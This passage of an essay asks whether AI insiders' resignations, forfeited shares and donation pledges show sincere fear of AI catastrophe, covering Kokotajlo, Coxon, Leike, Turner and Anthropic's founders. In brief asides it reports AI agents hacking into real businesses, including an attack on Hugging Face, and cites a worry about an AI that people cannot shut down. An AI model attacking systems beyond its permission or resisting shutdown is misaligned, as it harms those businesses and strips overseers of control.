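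Giving up the shares cannot show how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent and cared a great deal about being free to warn people might have made the same choice. The blurb for his 2026 interview attributes to him a 70 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction, but the interview's title refers to a 70 per cent chance of AI "going horribly wrong", which might mean something less than extinction.

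### Others who refused to sign

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, says he turned down a similar offer in 2024. By his account, OpenAI fired him shortly before he was due to receive equity worth nearly $1 million, then offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents. OpenAI had not publicly responded to his account more than a week after he gave it.

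If his account is accurate, Aschenbrenner's loss was more certain than Kokotajlo's. His shares had not vested, so OpenAI's later promise about vested units did not cover them. But he didn't choose to leave, and anger at being fired might have made him unwilling to sign anything.

His fears were also different. He had sent OpenAI's board a memo warning that foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal the company's models and research. When he explained his firing, he talked about weak security and broken commitments rather than extinction. His refusal is good evidence that he wanted to speak freely about how OpenAI was run, but much weaker evidence that he feared AI would kill everyone.

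OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had never taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". The plural suggests that Kokotajlo was not the only person to refuse. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to work on AI and law, said publicly that he had no obligation to avoid disparaging the company. He may have refused to sign, or OpenAI may never have asked him to make that promise.

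The secrecy clause makes it impossible to work out what proportion of worried employees refused to sign, because only those who refused could disclose their choice. William Saunders, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when a forum user asked why. He may have been bound by the agreement or unwilling to explain.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were among 13 current and former AI company employees who signed an open letter in June 2024. Among other things, they asked AI companies to promise never to punish risk-related criticism by interfering with vested equity. Two of the former OpenAI employees signed anonymously, although OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to their vested equity. They may have distrusted the company's new promise or worried about how future employers would react.

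Kokotajlo's act is persuasive partly because he refused before OpenAI had backed down in public.

### Coxon's departure before the cliff

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger from AI. He had been there for four months, and he told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

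According to Mills, none of his Anthropic equity had vested. This is almost certainly right, because a person who leaves after four months under a six-month cliff keeps nothing. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard (2026), wrote that he resigned before his shares "fully" vested. That might suggest that he kept some, but it is also true of someone whose shares had not vested at all.

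Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who left other labs, particularly Google, after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. The contrast is partly fair, but it overstates his sacrifice. A researcher who leaves after five years usually forfeits unvested shares from more recent grants too. Coxon lost all his Anthropic shares because he had worked there so briefly, which also meant he had earned only a small part of them.

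### An illustration of what he gave up

Neither the size of Coxon's grant nor that of a typical Anthropic researcher is public, so the following figures are only an illustration. They assume Anthropic promised him $1.5 million in shares a year for four years, which was the average stock pay per OpenAI employee in 2025, according to Quartz. They also assume the company set the number of shares using the $25.91 price from its April 2026 tender offer, and that an eighth would have vested after six months.

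| Part of the grant | At $25.91 a share | At the listing price of $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months already worked | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Two more months, up to the cliff | $0.25 million | $0.8 million |
| The remaining 42 months | $5.25 million | $16.8 million |

On these assumptions, someone could say that Coxon gave up $19 million, but nearly all of that would have been payment for three and a half years of work he never did. The loss most like Kokotajlo's is in the top row, which shows the pay for work Coxon had already done and lost because he left before the vesting cliff.

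The top two rows together show that Coxon would have earned shares worth between $750,000 and $2.4 million if he had stayed two months longer, until November. Even the higher figure depends on the day chosen, because Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 within a week and closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Coxon could not have known those prices in September, though anyone who expected a successful listing would have guessed that the shares were worth more than in April.

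The timing is the best evidence of sincerity in Coxon's departure. Someone who merely disliked the job or wanted a rest had a strong reason to stay another two months. Coxon either felt that he could not go on with the work or thought that the warning should not wait, and both fit a sincere fear. Leaving early also made a better story, since he could tell reporters that he had no stake in Anthropic's success. But hundreds of thousands of dollars is a lot to give up for that, unless he expected the attention to be worth at least as much.

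He still had his OpenAI shares, so the loss would have hurt him less than the threat to Kokotajlo's savings hurt Kokotajlo. If those shares were worth $4.5 million (three years of stock pay at the same average), and leaving aside his other savings, two more months at Anthropic would have increased his wealth by 17 per cent at the April price, or by 53 per cent at the listing price. Judged by proportional changes in wealth, Kokotajlo made the harder decision if he saw more than an 8 per cent chance of losing his shares (or 23 per cent, using the listing price). An OpenAI stake larger than $4.5 million would lower both thresholds.

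Coxon would have lost little by giving up the remaining 42 months of shares if he had moved to another lab that paid as well. He told AFP that he plans to work for a non-profit instead, which would make the loss of future income real. But he has not ruled out returning to a lab, so the loss may not be permanent.

### The Stanford exchange

On 9 November 2026, Coxon spoke at Stanford University with Rob Reich, a political scientist. Reich asked him whether holding OpenAI shares might undermine his warnings about AI. Coxon agreed that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground. "I like money, bro," he said. "I agree, it's blood money."

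Reich told Coxon that he could take the moral high ground, and Coxon conceded that he could. When Reich asked why he didn't, Coxon said that his arguments might be easier to make without the shares, but that he liked the money. He added that he would donate it "if I thought for a moment that donating it would change anything". Reich suggested that a donation would give him more moral credibility, and Coxon replied, "I agree, but you could also stop asking the question." Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon said, "Yeah." NDTV, which reported the exchange, noted that Coxon has not disclosed how many OpenAI shares he holds or what they are worth.

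People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he reversed his position and promised to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard.

His refusal at Stanford is weaker evidence against his sincerity than the mockery implied. Most people who don't believe the warnings would keep their shares, but so would many who do. If 95 per cent of insincere people in his position and 80 per cent of sincere ones would keep them, an observer who was 86 per cent confident of his sincerity should become 84 per cent confident. The shares also gave him little reason to exaggerate the danger, because his stake in OpenAI would probably lose value if governments slowed the labs down, as he wants. He would profit from alarming warnings only if they work as advertising for the labs, and he had accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives.

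Coxon's refusal to give up his shares fits a belief that AI *could* kill everyone soon better than a belief that it will. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and Coxon told AFP that highly dangerous AI systems could exist by the end of that year. In his resignation post he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone nearly certain of this would expect to have perhaps two years to enjoy the money. If Coxon put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, the shares would keep most of their value to him.

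His stated reason for keeping the shares, that donating them would change nothing, was poor. A few million dollars would probably have had little effect on companies valued at more than a trillion. But he had just agreed that a donation would make him more credible. He has also argued that only political action can slow the labs, and political action depends on persuading people. By his own account, then, giving up the shares would have helped. The simplest explanation for keeping them is the one he gave first, that he wanted the money.

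Coxon's admission of a selfish motive in front of an audience makes it a little more likely that he says what he thinks on other subjects too. Someone inventing a fear to win admiration would have had good reason to offer a nobler excuse, and Coxon had several available, such as that he was keeping the shares to support himself while he warned the public. However, he may not have expected the admission to harm him much if he was thinking about how the joke would go down in the lecture hall and not how it would look in a short clip online.

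### A pledge made under pressure

The promise to donate might eventually cost Coxon more than leaving Anthropic did, but it is weaker evidence of his sincerity. He had earned nothing he could sell in four months at Anthropic, while three years at OpenAI may have left him with several million dollars. But he made the pledge only after people had publicly shamed him for not making it. By then his influence depended on people believing him, and the pledge was an obvious way to win back their trust. An insincere person who had built a public role on such warnings would have had nearly the same reason to pledge. The promise would have been much stronger evidence if he had made it in September, before anyone had asked for it.

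His choice of recipients slightly strengthens the evidence that he believes his warnings. A person who feared AI would want the money to go to AI safety organisations, but choosing them was also the obvious way to answer the charge of hypocrisy.

Dario Amodei promised in 2010, while still a student, to give away 10 per cent of his lifetime income, according to Infobae. He had no AI fortune then and no critics to appease, so the promise is good evidence that he was generous. But it is hardly evidence that he feared AI, because the pledge then concerned extreme poverty. The organisation that runs it widened the wording only in 2014, which let members count donations to reduce technological risks. Coxon's pledge does concern the danger of AI, but he had a strong selfish reason to make it.

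Nothing suggests that Coxon's pledge is legally binding. AFP mentioned no contract, trust or other instrument, and he had not named the organisations that would receive the money. Without a named recipient, it is hard to see who could demand payment. He could still change the amount, the timing or the cause. Because he has not disclosed the size of his stake, outsiders would struggle to check whether he had given all of it away.

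Sincere donors also often give less than they promise. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said in the same article that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

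For years OpenAI did not let current or former employees donate their equity. In November 2025 it invited those with eligible shares to do so, Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. If Coxon's shares do not qualify for such a round, he may have to wait until he can sell them, possibly some time after OpenAI goes public. Few people are likely to be watching by then, so keeping his promise would be better evidence of his sincerity than making it was.

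## Resigning in protest

Daniel Kokotajlo defied a threat to his vested shares, and Jacob Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest. But most insiders who resign over AI keep what they have earned and explain publicly why they are leaving. They usually lose less money than it appears, so observers have to rely more on their explanations and on what they do next.

### Hinton and Leike

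Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. A New York Times article implied that he had left to criticise the company. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Strictly speaking, this was not a protest resignation, because he did not object to anything Google had done. He had changed his mind about the technology, having previously thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

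Geoffrey Hinton gave up little by leaving Google. The company had paid $44 million for his three-person firm in 2013, he was past the usual retirement age, and he took no other job in the industry. A wealthy man of 75 might retire for many reasons. He probably sacrificed more by telling the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Scientists rarely disparage the achievement that made them famous, and he had easier ways to win admiration if that was all he wanted.

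Hinton's case fits poorly with Ball's claim, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the idea of AI destroying humanity is "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Hinton felt free to tell that story only after he left the industry. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi makes a similar point about current staff. He writes that AI companies discourage them from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, which would be odd if the companies wanted to spread the fear. The argument has some force, but companies control what their staff say about most subjects. An executive who liked a carefully worded warning might still not want thousands of employees making up their own.

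Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest in May 2024. He had worked there for more than three years and co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a series of posts on X, he called building such systems "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by NDTV.

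Eleven days later Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, where he now leads safety research, according to The American Bazaar. Someone who thought nobody should build superhuman AI would hardly have joined another company trying to build it. Leike seems to have believed that the technology was dangerous and that OpenAI was the wrong place to make it safe.

The move also means he probably gave up little. He could expect Anthropic to pay him well, and he may have ended up richer for leaving, although he couldn't have counted on the later rise in its share price.

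Leike did take one risk by posting his criticism on 17 May, the day Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreement and several days before the company promised not to take back vested units. Unless OpenAI had offered him different terms, he was at some risk of losing his units whether or not he had signed. However, the press was already attacking the policy, so he had better reason than Kokotajlo to expect the company to back down.

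### Two resignations in one week

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He left on 9 February 2026, telling colleagues in a letter that "the world is in peril". He later republished the letter, under the name mrinank, in *Why I Left Anthropic*. Newspapers widely repeated that sentence. In the next one, he wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises.

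Sharma's resignation letter does not mention extinction, though he may well fear it. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* described the letter as referring to existential risks tied to advanced AI, but that reading is too narrow. Sharma cited a book on the "meta-crisis", a supposed common cause of the world's troubles, and wrote that humanity's wisdom must grow as fast as its power. His final project at Anthropic was about whether AI assistants could "make us less human". The American Bazaar reports that his research found thousands of conversations a day that might distort a user's view of reality, though severe cases were rare.

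He did complain about Anthropic, though gently. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same in himself and in society. He also praised his colleagues' kindness and sincerity and said he had achieved what he wanted to there. A person could write all of this out of alarm, exhaustion or a wish to live differently.

Sharma seems to have got very little in return for leaving. He hoped to take a poetry degree and do more coaching and group work. He planned to return to Britain and let himself "become invisible for a period of time", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*. When podcasts and news programmes invited him on, which he said he had not expected, he announced a period of silence. These choices make it unlikely that he was after fame or a better job. They are good evidence that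 he meant what he wrote, but he wrote too broadly to show how likely he thinks any particular disaster is.

Zoë Hitzig was much more specific. She is an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI and also held a junior fellowship at Harvard, so she had another position to go to. She resigned the same week as Sharma, just as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

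Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, creating what Hitzig called an "archive of human candor". She worried that a company earning money from these conversations would have a reason to make people depend on the product and to influence them in ways nobody yet understood, though she did not consider advertising immoral in itself. ABP Live's *AI Researchers Rebelling Against Their Own Companies Is No Real Turning Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it does not sell chat data to advertisers and keeps advertisements away from sensitive conversations about health or politics. Hitzig objected mainly to the incentive, which those rules leave in place.

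CNN (2026) presented both departures as part of a wave of staff who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell" as they left. Hitzig's warning had nothing to do with extinction, and someone who thought the idea that AI could cause extinction was absurd could have written the same essay.

### Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner had spent more than two years at Google DeepMind trying to make sure that powerful AI does what people intend. His resignation grew out of a separate campaign, which he began after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January 2026. He looked for ways to stop Google selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he broadened this over the following months into an attempt to prevent an unrestricted military deal.

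Turner organised a petition that more than 250 employees backed. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, Turner says, let it "wilt unattended". By his account, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign and largely ignored his warnings that it would. Google signed in April. Turner announced his resignation that July in the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), writing that Google had accepted even weaker restrictions than OpenAI and that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience".

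Google told reporters that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Turner, who left over the contract, objects that it does not bind anyone to those positions. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned because of the contract.

Turner also tried to hold others to their word. In 2018 Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself had pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a short version of his essay posted under the name turntrout, he wrote that the signatories' honest options were to "explain, renounce the pledge, or quit". Signing the pledge had required no sacrifice in 2018, when nobody was asking them to turn down a contract.

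Dean left Google that August. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the pledge, but admitted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Counting Dean among the protesters would therefore mean guessing at his motives.

When NDTV asked Turner why safety researchers were leaving well-paid jobs, he pointed to AI agents that had hacked into real businesses. That may explain other resignations, but he gave a different reason for his own. He had been fighting the Pentagon deal for months before OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July.

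### What would have kept them

One way to sort these reasons is by what the employer could have done to keep the person. Turner's proposal set out terms on which Google could have worked with the Pentagon, and if Google had insisted on them, he would presumably have stayed while DeepMind went on building more capable AI. Hitzig might have stayed if OpenAI had found another way to pay for ChatGPT. Both may also fear human extinction, but that fear isn't needed to explain either resignation.

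Leike might have stayed at OpenAI if he had gotten more computing power and a larger say. He wanted the computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI, so his demand makes most sense if he was afraid of it. But managers in any industry sometimes resign after losing a fight over resources, and an ambitious man without that fear might have done the same. He went on to do the same kind of work at Anthropic, which makes ambition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

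Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in autumn 2026, is a contrasting case. He worked on chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he said that he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, but that AI was "already progressing too fast, so I had to quit". Google could have offered him little except to abandon the project or move him to another one. His reason applies to every company that speeds up AI. He did not say in that statement whether he feared extinction, unemployment or something else.

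David Robinson left OpenAI the same autumn after three and a half years. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots but was far too loose for AI agents that act in the world. He wanted redundancy like aviation's, where one tired mechanic cannot cause a disaster. His greatest worry was an AI system with its own agenda that people could not shut down, though he thought this was still "a little ways out". His reasons for leaving therefore included both fear of the technology and distrust of the company.

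The table rates each resignation as evidence of two beliefs. The ratings are judgements based on the person's stated reasons and what they did next.

| Person | Main stated reason | Fear of losing control of AI, or of extinction | Distrust of the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Moderate | None; he praised Google |
| Leike | Safety lost out to products | Moderate | Strong |
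| Sharma | Several connected crises, and pressure on values | Weak | Moderate |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | None | Strong |
| Turner | A Pentagon contract with weak limits | Weak | Strong |
| O'Callahan | AI is progressing too fast | Moderate | Weak |
| Robinson | A safety culture unfit for AI agents | Moderate | Strong |

Lists of departures hide these differences. In *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, Nikitas (2026) grouped Coxon with nine other scientists who had resigned, and described their concerns as safety, transparency and commercial pressure. Ten such resignations are good evidence that people inside the labs have serious objections, but not all of them are evidence that insiders expect AI to kill everyone.

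Distrust of a company still matters to someone worried about extinction, because a company that drops a promise about weapons when a customer objects may also drop a promise to delay a dangerous model when a rival is about to release one. "Pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power," Turner wrote. He named Anthropic as an exception, since it kept its limits on military use despite government pressure.

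### What changed their minds

On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The next day a Chinese commentator writing as 不懂经 (2026) discussed the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an essay on why leading researchers abandon their companies. In the commentator's reading, the interviewees knew about the dangers before they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and the people who ran them.

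Coxon said he had become frightened of the models that Anthropic expected to train next, because he thought they might soon come up with research ideas as good as a human's. He had also assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached. But after speaking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year, he had the impression that some people there no longer expected governments to regulate in time, or countries to cooperate, and he decided to leave.

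Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the Superalignment team, before he moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that company too. He thought both companies had found a reason to keep racing. OpenAI emphasized the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks. People at Anthropic talked more about the risks, but argued that the company had to stay ahead of its competitors because they were irresponsible.

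Kokotajlo, who had talked with people at Anthropic since its founding, called this kind of reasoning moral debt. A company gathers power now and promises to use it for good later, and it can put off keeping that promise for as long as it has rivals. He had tried to change OpenAI from inside, but he said its leaders were good at listening to everyone's concerns and agreeing with them, and then did nothing.

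Others had narrower reasons. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, was mainly concerned with how people would cope with losing their jobs. She thought debates about AI safety had neglected this because they focused on present-day bias or distant extinction. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, went on to found AVERI, an organisation that wants to audit AI companies so that they don't assess themselves.

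These accounts help explain why people who have feared AI for years resign when they do. A researcher who fears AI but trusts her employer has reason to stay and help. If she loses that trust, resigning can suddenly become worthwhile, even if her estimate of the danger has not changed. Her resignation is then evidence that she both fears AI and distrusts the company, because she would have stayed if she trusted it and would have had less reason to protest if she thought AI was harmless.

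The interviews are weak evidence of how common this pattern is. The magazine spoke only to former employees who were willing to talk, and a person who has lost faith in a company is more likely to give such an interview than one who left for a higher salary. People also simplify their motives in hindsight, and can credit one conversation for a decision that grew out of a long build-up of boredom, quarrels and doubt.

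### What resigning costs

The case for discounting these resignations is that long-serving staff generally keep their vested shares when they leave. After three years on a standard four-year schedule, someone like Leike would have vested three-quarters of his first grant. Turner's position was even easier in one respect, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, is publicly traded and its staff don't have to wait years to sell their shares.

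Skilled researchers also find work quickly. Axios reported in August 2026 that several of Google's top researchers, including a joint leader of its Gemini models, had left for rival labs. So people who have given no warnings about AI make much the same move as Leike did. Changing labs is so common and so well paid that it reveals little about a person's fears, and an observer has to rely on the public criticism that comes with it.

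The main reply is that leaving a fast-growing company can mean giving up much more than ordinary pay. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in 2024 and received options on 200,000 shares at $1.30 each, vesting over four years. The number of shares is invented, but the price is real. If the researcher left in early 2026, half the options would still be unvested.

| Share price | Value of the 100,000 unvested options, after paying to exercise them |
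|---|---|
| $17.66 (end of 2025) | $1.6 million |
| $83 (listing, November 2026) | $8.2 million |

A rival that paid $1.5 million a year in stock, OpenAI's average in 2025, would have given this researcher $3 million over the remaining two years. That is nearly twice what the options were worth at the end of 2025, so moving would have cost nothing at the prices of the time. But it is well under half of what the options were worth at the listing price. Early employees received their shares when the company was small, while a new employer has to pay in shares at today's price. Anyone who foresaw the rise was therefore making a real sacrifice by leaving, even for another well-paid job, unless the rival's shares rose as fast.

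Someone who leaves the industry, as Sharma planned to, loses the whole amount whatever the price. The next job is therefore a better guide to how much someone sacrificed than the resignation letter. By that measure, Sharma probably gave up more than Leike, although Leike was better known and made the sharper accusation.

Public criticism can also limit where a person can work next, depending on its target. It can help a career within the industry if it targets one lab, but usually not if it targets all of them. Leike's attack on OpenAI did him no harm at Anthropic, and may even have made him more attractive to a company that advertises its concern for safety. Turner has been less careful about his prospects. He told NDTV that OpenAI had been "very bad for the world overall" and that Anthropic should slow down more on its own. With his resignation from Google, he has now publicly criticised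 all three leading labs. O'Callahan's reason would be just as awkward in an interview with any company that wants faster chips.

Other losses are harder to value in money. 不懂经 lists computing power, inside information, colleagues and a sense of identity among the things researchers give up, and reports that some interviewees compared leaving a lab to renouncing a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled another researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. Everyone who leaves faces such losses, whatever they believe. The losses make resigning on a whim less likely, but they also deter many people who are sincerely afraid.

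### The comparison with tobacco

Jeffrey Wigand, perhaps the best-known corporate whistleblower in America, was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. The following year the heads of the big American tobacco firms, including his former boss, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Wigand then told the television programme *60 Minutes* that his former company knew its business was delivering nicotine. The company sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and had investigators search his past for anything discreditable. He had earned about $300,000 a year at the company and became a schoolteacher on roughly a tenth of that.

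Wigand's testimony changed what people could reasonably believe about cigarettes, or at least about what the makers knew. The company denied the fact he disclosed, but he had been in a position to know it, and he would have been foolish to risk a lawsuit over something that documents could disprove. When an AI researcher resigns and says that AI could kill everyone, people who have read Anthropic's prospectus don't learn of a new hazard, because Anthropic says as much there.

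Critics have noticed how little such people disclose. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because his post offered general ideas and alleged no specific wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had made a similar complaint about the open letter that 13 current and former lab employees published in 2024. Landymore found Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

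This is partly because the danger lies in the future. Brown & Williamson had files on what nicotine did to smokers, but no lab can have records of what a superintelligent machine did to humanity, because nobody has built one. An insider may have seen worrying test results, but predicting extinction from them is a forecast, and outsiders can dispute it however sincere the forecaster is.

Insiders can reveal how their employer behaves, and the better resignation statements do. Leike disclosed that a team working on one of OpenAI's declared priorities had been short of computing power. Turner described how managers dealt with a detailed alternative to a military contract. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging when a model is too dangerous to release, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model launches. According to 不懂经, he wrote in *The Atlantic*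 that he and his colleagues rushed from one launch to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes. These accounts give outsiders a reason to doubt that a company that admits AI is dangerous is acting on that admission, and outsiders are unlikely to find such information in a prospectus. The accounts do not show that AI is dangerous.

Some people who resign may know more than they disclose. Sharma named two internal documents, one about planning for high-risk situations and the other about holding Anthropic to its safety mission. He wrote that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it. Wigand broke a similar agreement and had trouble in court and at home as a result. Outsiders could not easily tell a researcher who kept such documents secret from one who had nothing to disclose.

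## Founding a rival lab in the name of safety

Jan Leike left OpenAI for a lab that already existed. Other insiders with similar complaints started their own, and that choice is harder to interpret. A founder gives up a secure post but gets a large share of the new company, control over its work and some chance of enormous wealth. Someone who thinks the other labs are careless may want these things to build AI more carefully, but an ambitious person with no such fear may want them for their own sake. If the rewards outweigh what a founder gives up, both will start a lab, and observers learn little about what either believes.

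### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He ran its safety team and a team that studied "scaling laws", which describe how models gain ability as they train on more data. His sister Daniela became vice president of safety and policy. They left with five colleagues in December 2020 and launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express's *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

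According to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026), Daniela Amodei has said that the founders wanted an organisation that put safety and responsibility first. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman played a part.

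Both accounts could be true, since a person who thinks his boss is reckless will probably quarrel with him. But the founders were close, and two of them, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, had once shared a house with the Amodeis. Some of the seven may have left mainly because people they loved or trusted were leaving, so their joint departure is weaker evidence than seven independent judgements about OpenAI would be.

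Anthropic's early conduct fits the safety account. It had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. However, its first investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both effective altruists. Their movement tries to do the most good per dollar and came to treat AI as a major danger, so founders who cared only about raising money from such people would also have put safety first.

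### What a founder could expect in 2021

In early 2021, Anthropic's founders had nothing to sell, and the release of ChatGPT was nearly two years away. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put tens of millions of dollars into the first funding round, a large sum for a new company but tiny by the standards of 2026. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing in November 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what the founders expected to gain when they started.

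An invented example shows how such a gamble might have looked. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in savings and would earn another $4 million by staying at a large lab for four years. If she starts a company instead, she earns $1 million over the same period and owns 8 per cent of the company. It has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $2 billion, which would make her share worth $160 million. Otherwise, it becomes worthless. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that she cares about proportional changes in her wealth.

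| Choice | Wealth if the company fails | Wealth if it succeeds | Average | Chance of success at which founding matches staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the large lab | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million | – |
| Found a company and keep the shares | $3 million | $163 million | $19 million | 17% |
| Found a company and give away 80% of the shares | $3 million | $35 million | $6.2 million | 28% |

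An insider who founds a company would on average end up with three times as much money as if she had stayed. A cautious insider would still stay, because the chance of success is 10 per cent and she would want at least a 17 per cent chance. Founding the company would therefore be a sacrifice for her and some evidence that she believes her warnings, but someone who enjoys risk or is confident of beating the odds would find the gamble attractive anyway. People who start companies tend to be confident, so an observer should assume that many who don't believe the warnings would also take the gamble.

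Amodei had studied how reliably models improve with scale, which gave him more reason than most people to expect powerful AI, and so to fear it. The same research also gave him reason to expect that a company building it would make a fortune.

Even in hindsight, leaving OpenAI was not obviously the better financial choice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who stayed, disclosed in court in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders each held about $20 billion of shares at the listing price. Brockman helped found OpenAI and may well have had a larger stake than any of the seven would have earned there, but they would probably have become very rich by staying too.

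### The pledge to give away 80 per cent

Amodei set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, ten months before the listing, and the company repeated it in its prospectus. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $140 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of that, or $112 billion, and would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Each founder would keep close to the average, because Financial Express lists individual holdings of 241 million to 245 million shares.

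The pledge would cost the founders somewhat less than $112 billion, because a founder who sold the shares instead might owe a third of the proceeds in tax. People who donate shares directly can usually avoid that tax.

Nobody can enforce the pledges. The company's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). They had not distributed any of the money by 29 November (Takvim, *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu*, 2026).

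That was only ten days after the shares began trading, and the lock-up covers most of the founders' holdings for up to a year. But each founder received about $280 million in cash, before fees and taxes, by selling shares in the offering, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026).

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away their Anthropic shares before the listing, while the founders have so far made only a revocable promise. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, KSL reports. They were already billionaires, so the loss probably made little difference to how they live.

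The table suggests that a binding pledge in 2021 would have been good evidence about why the founders left OpenAI. If the researcher in the example had bound herself at the start to give away 80 per cent of her shares, founding the company would have left her with $6.2 million on average, barely more than the $6 million she would have had by staying. She would have needed some reason other than money to take the risk. The founders announced a revocable pledge five years later, when the 20 per cent they planned to keep was already worth billions.

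It is also hard to say how much giving up $16 billion hurts someone who has $20 billion. It hurts less than losing $400,000 hurts a family that has $500,000, because the family might lose its home and the founder would still have $4 billion. Yet both lose 80% of their wealth. The assumption that equal proportional losses hurt equally works tolerably well for ordinary employees, but not for people who have more money than they could spend.

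Founders might miss power more than money, and the pledge takes little power from them. The seven control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company. A founder keeps a say in how that company votes as long as they retain at least 2 per cent of the shares they held at the listing, so by Sataua's account, they could give away 98 per cent of their stake and still keep that say.

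### Fear of AI or a habit of giving

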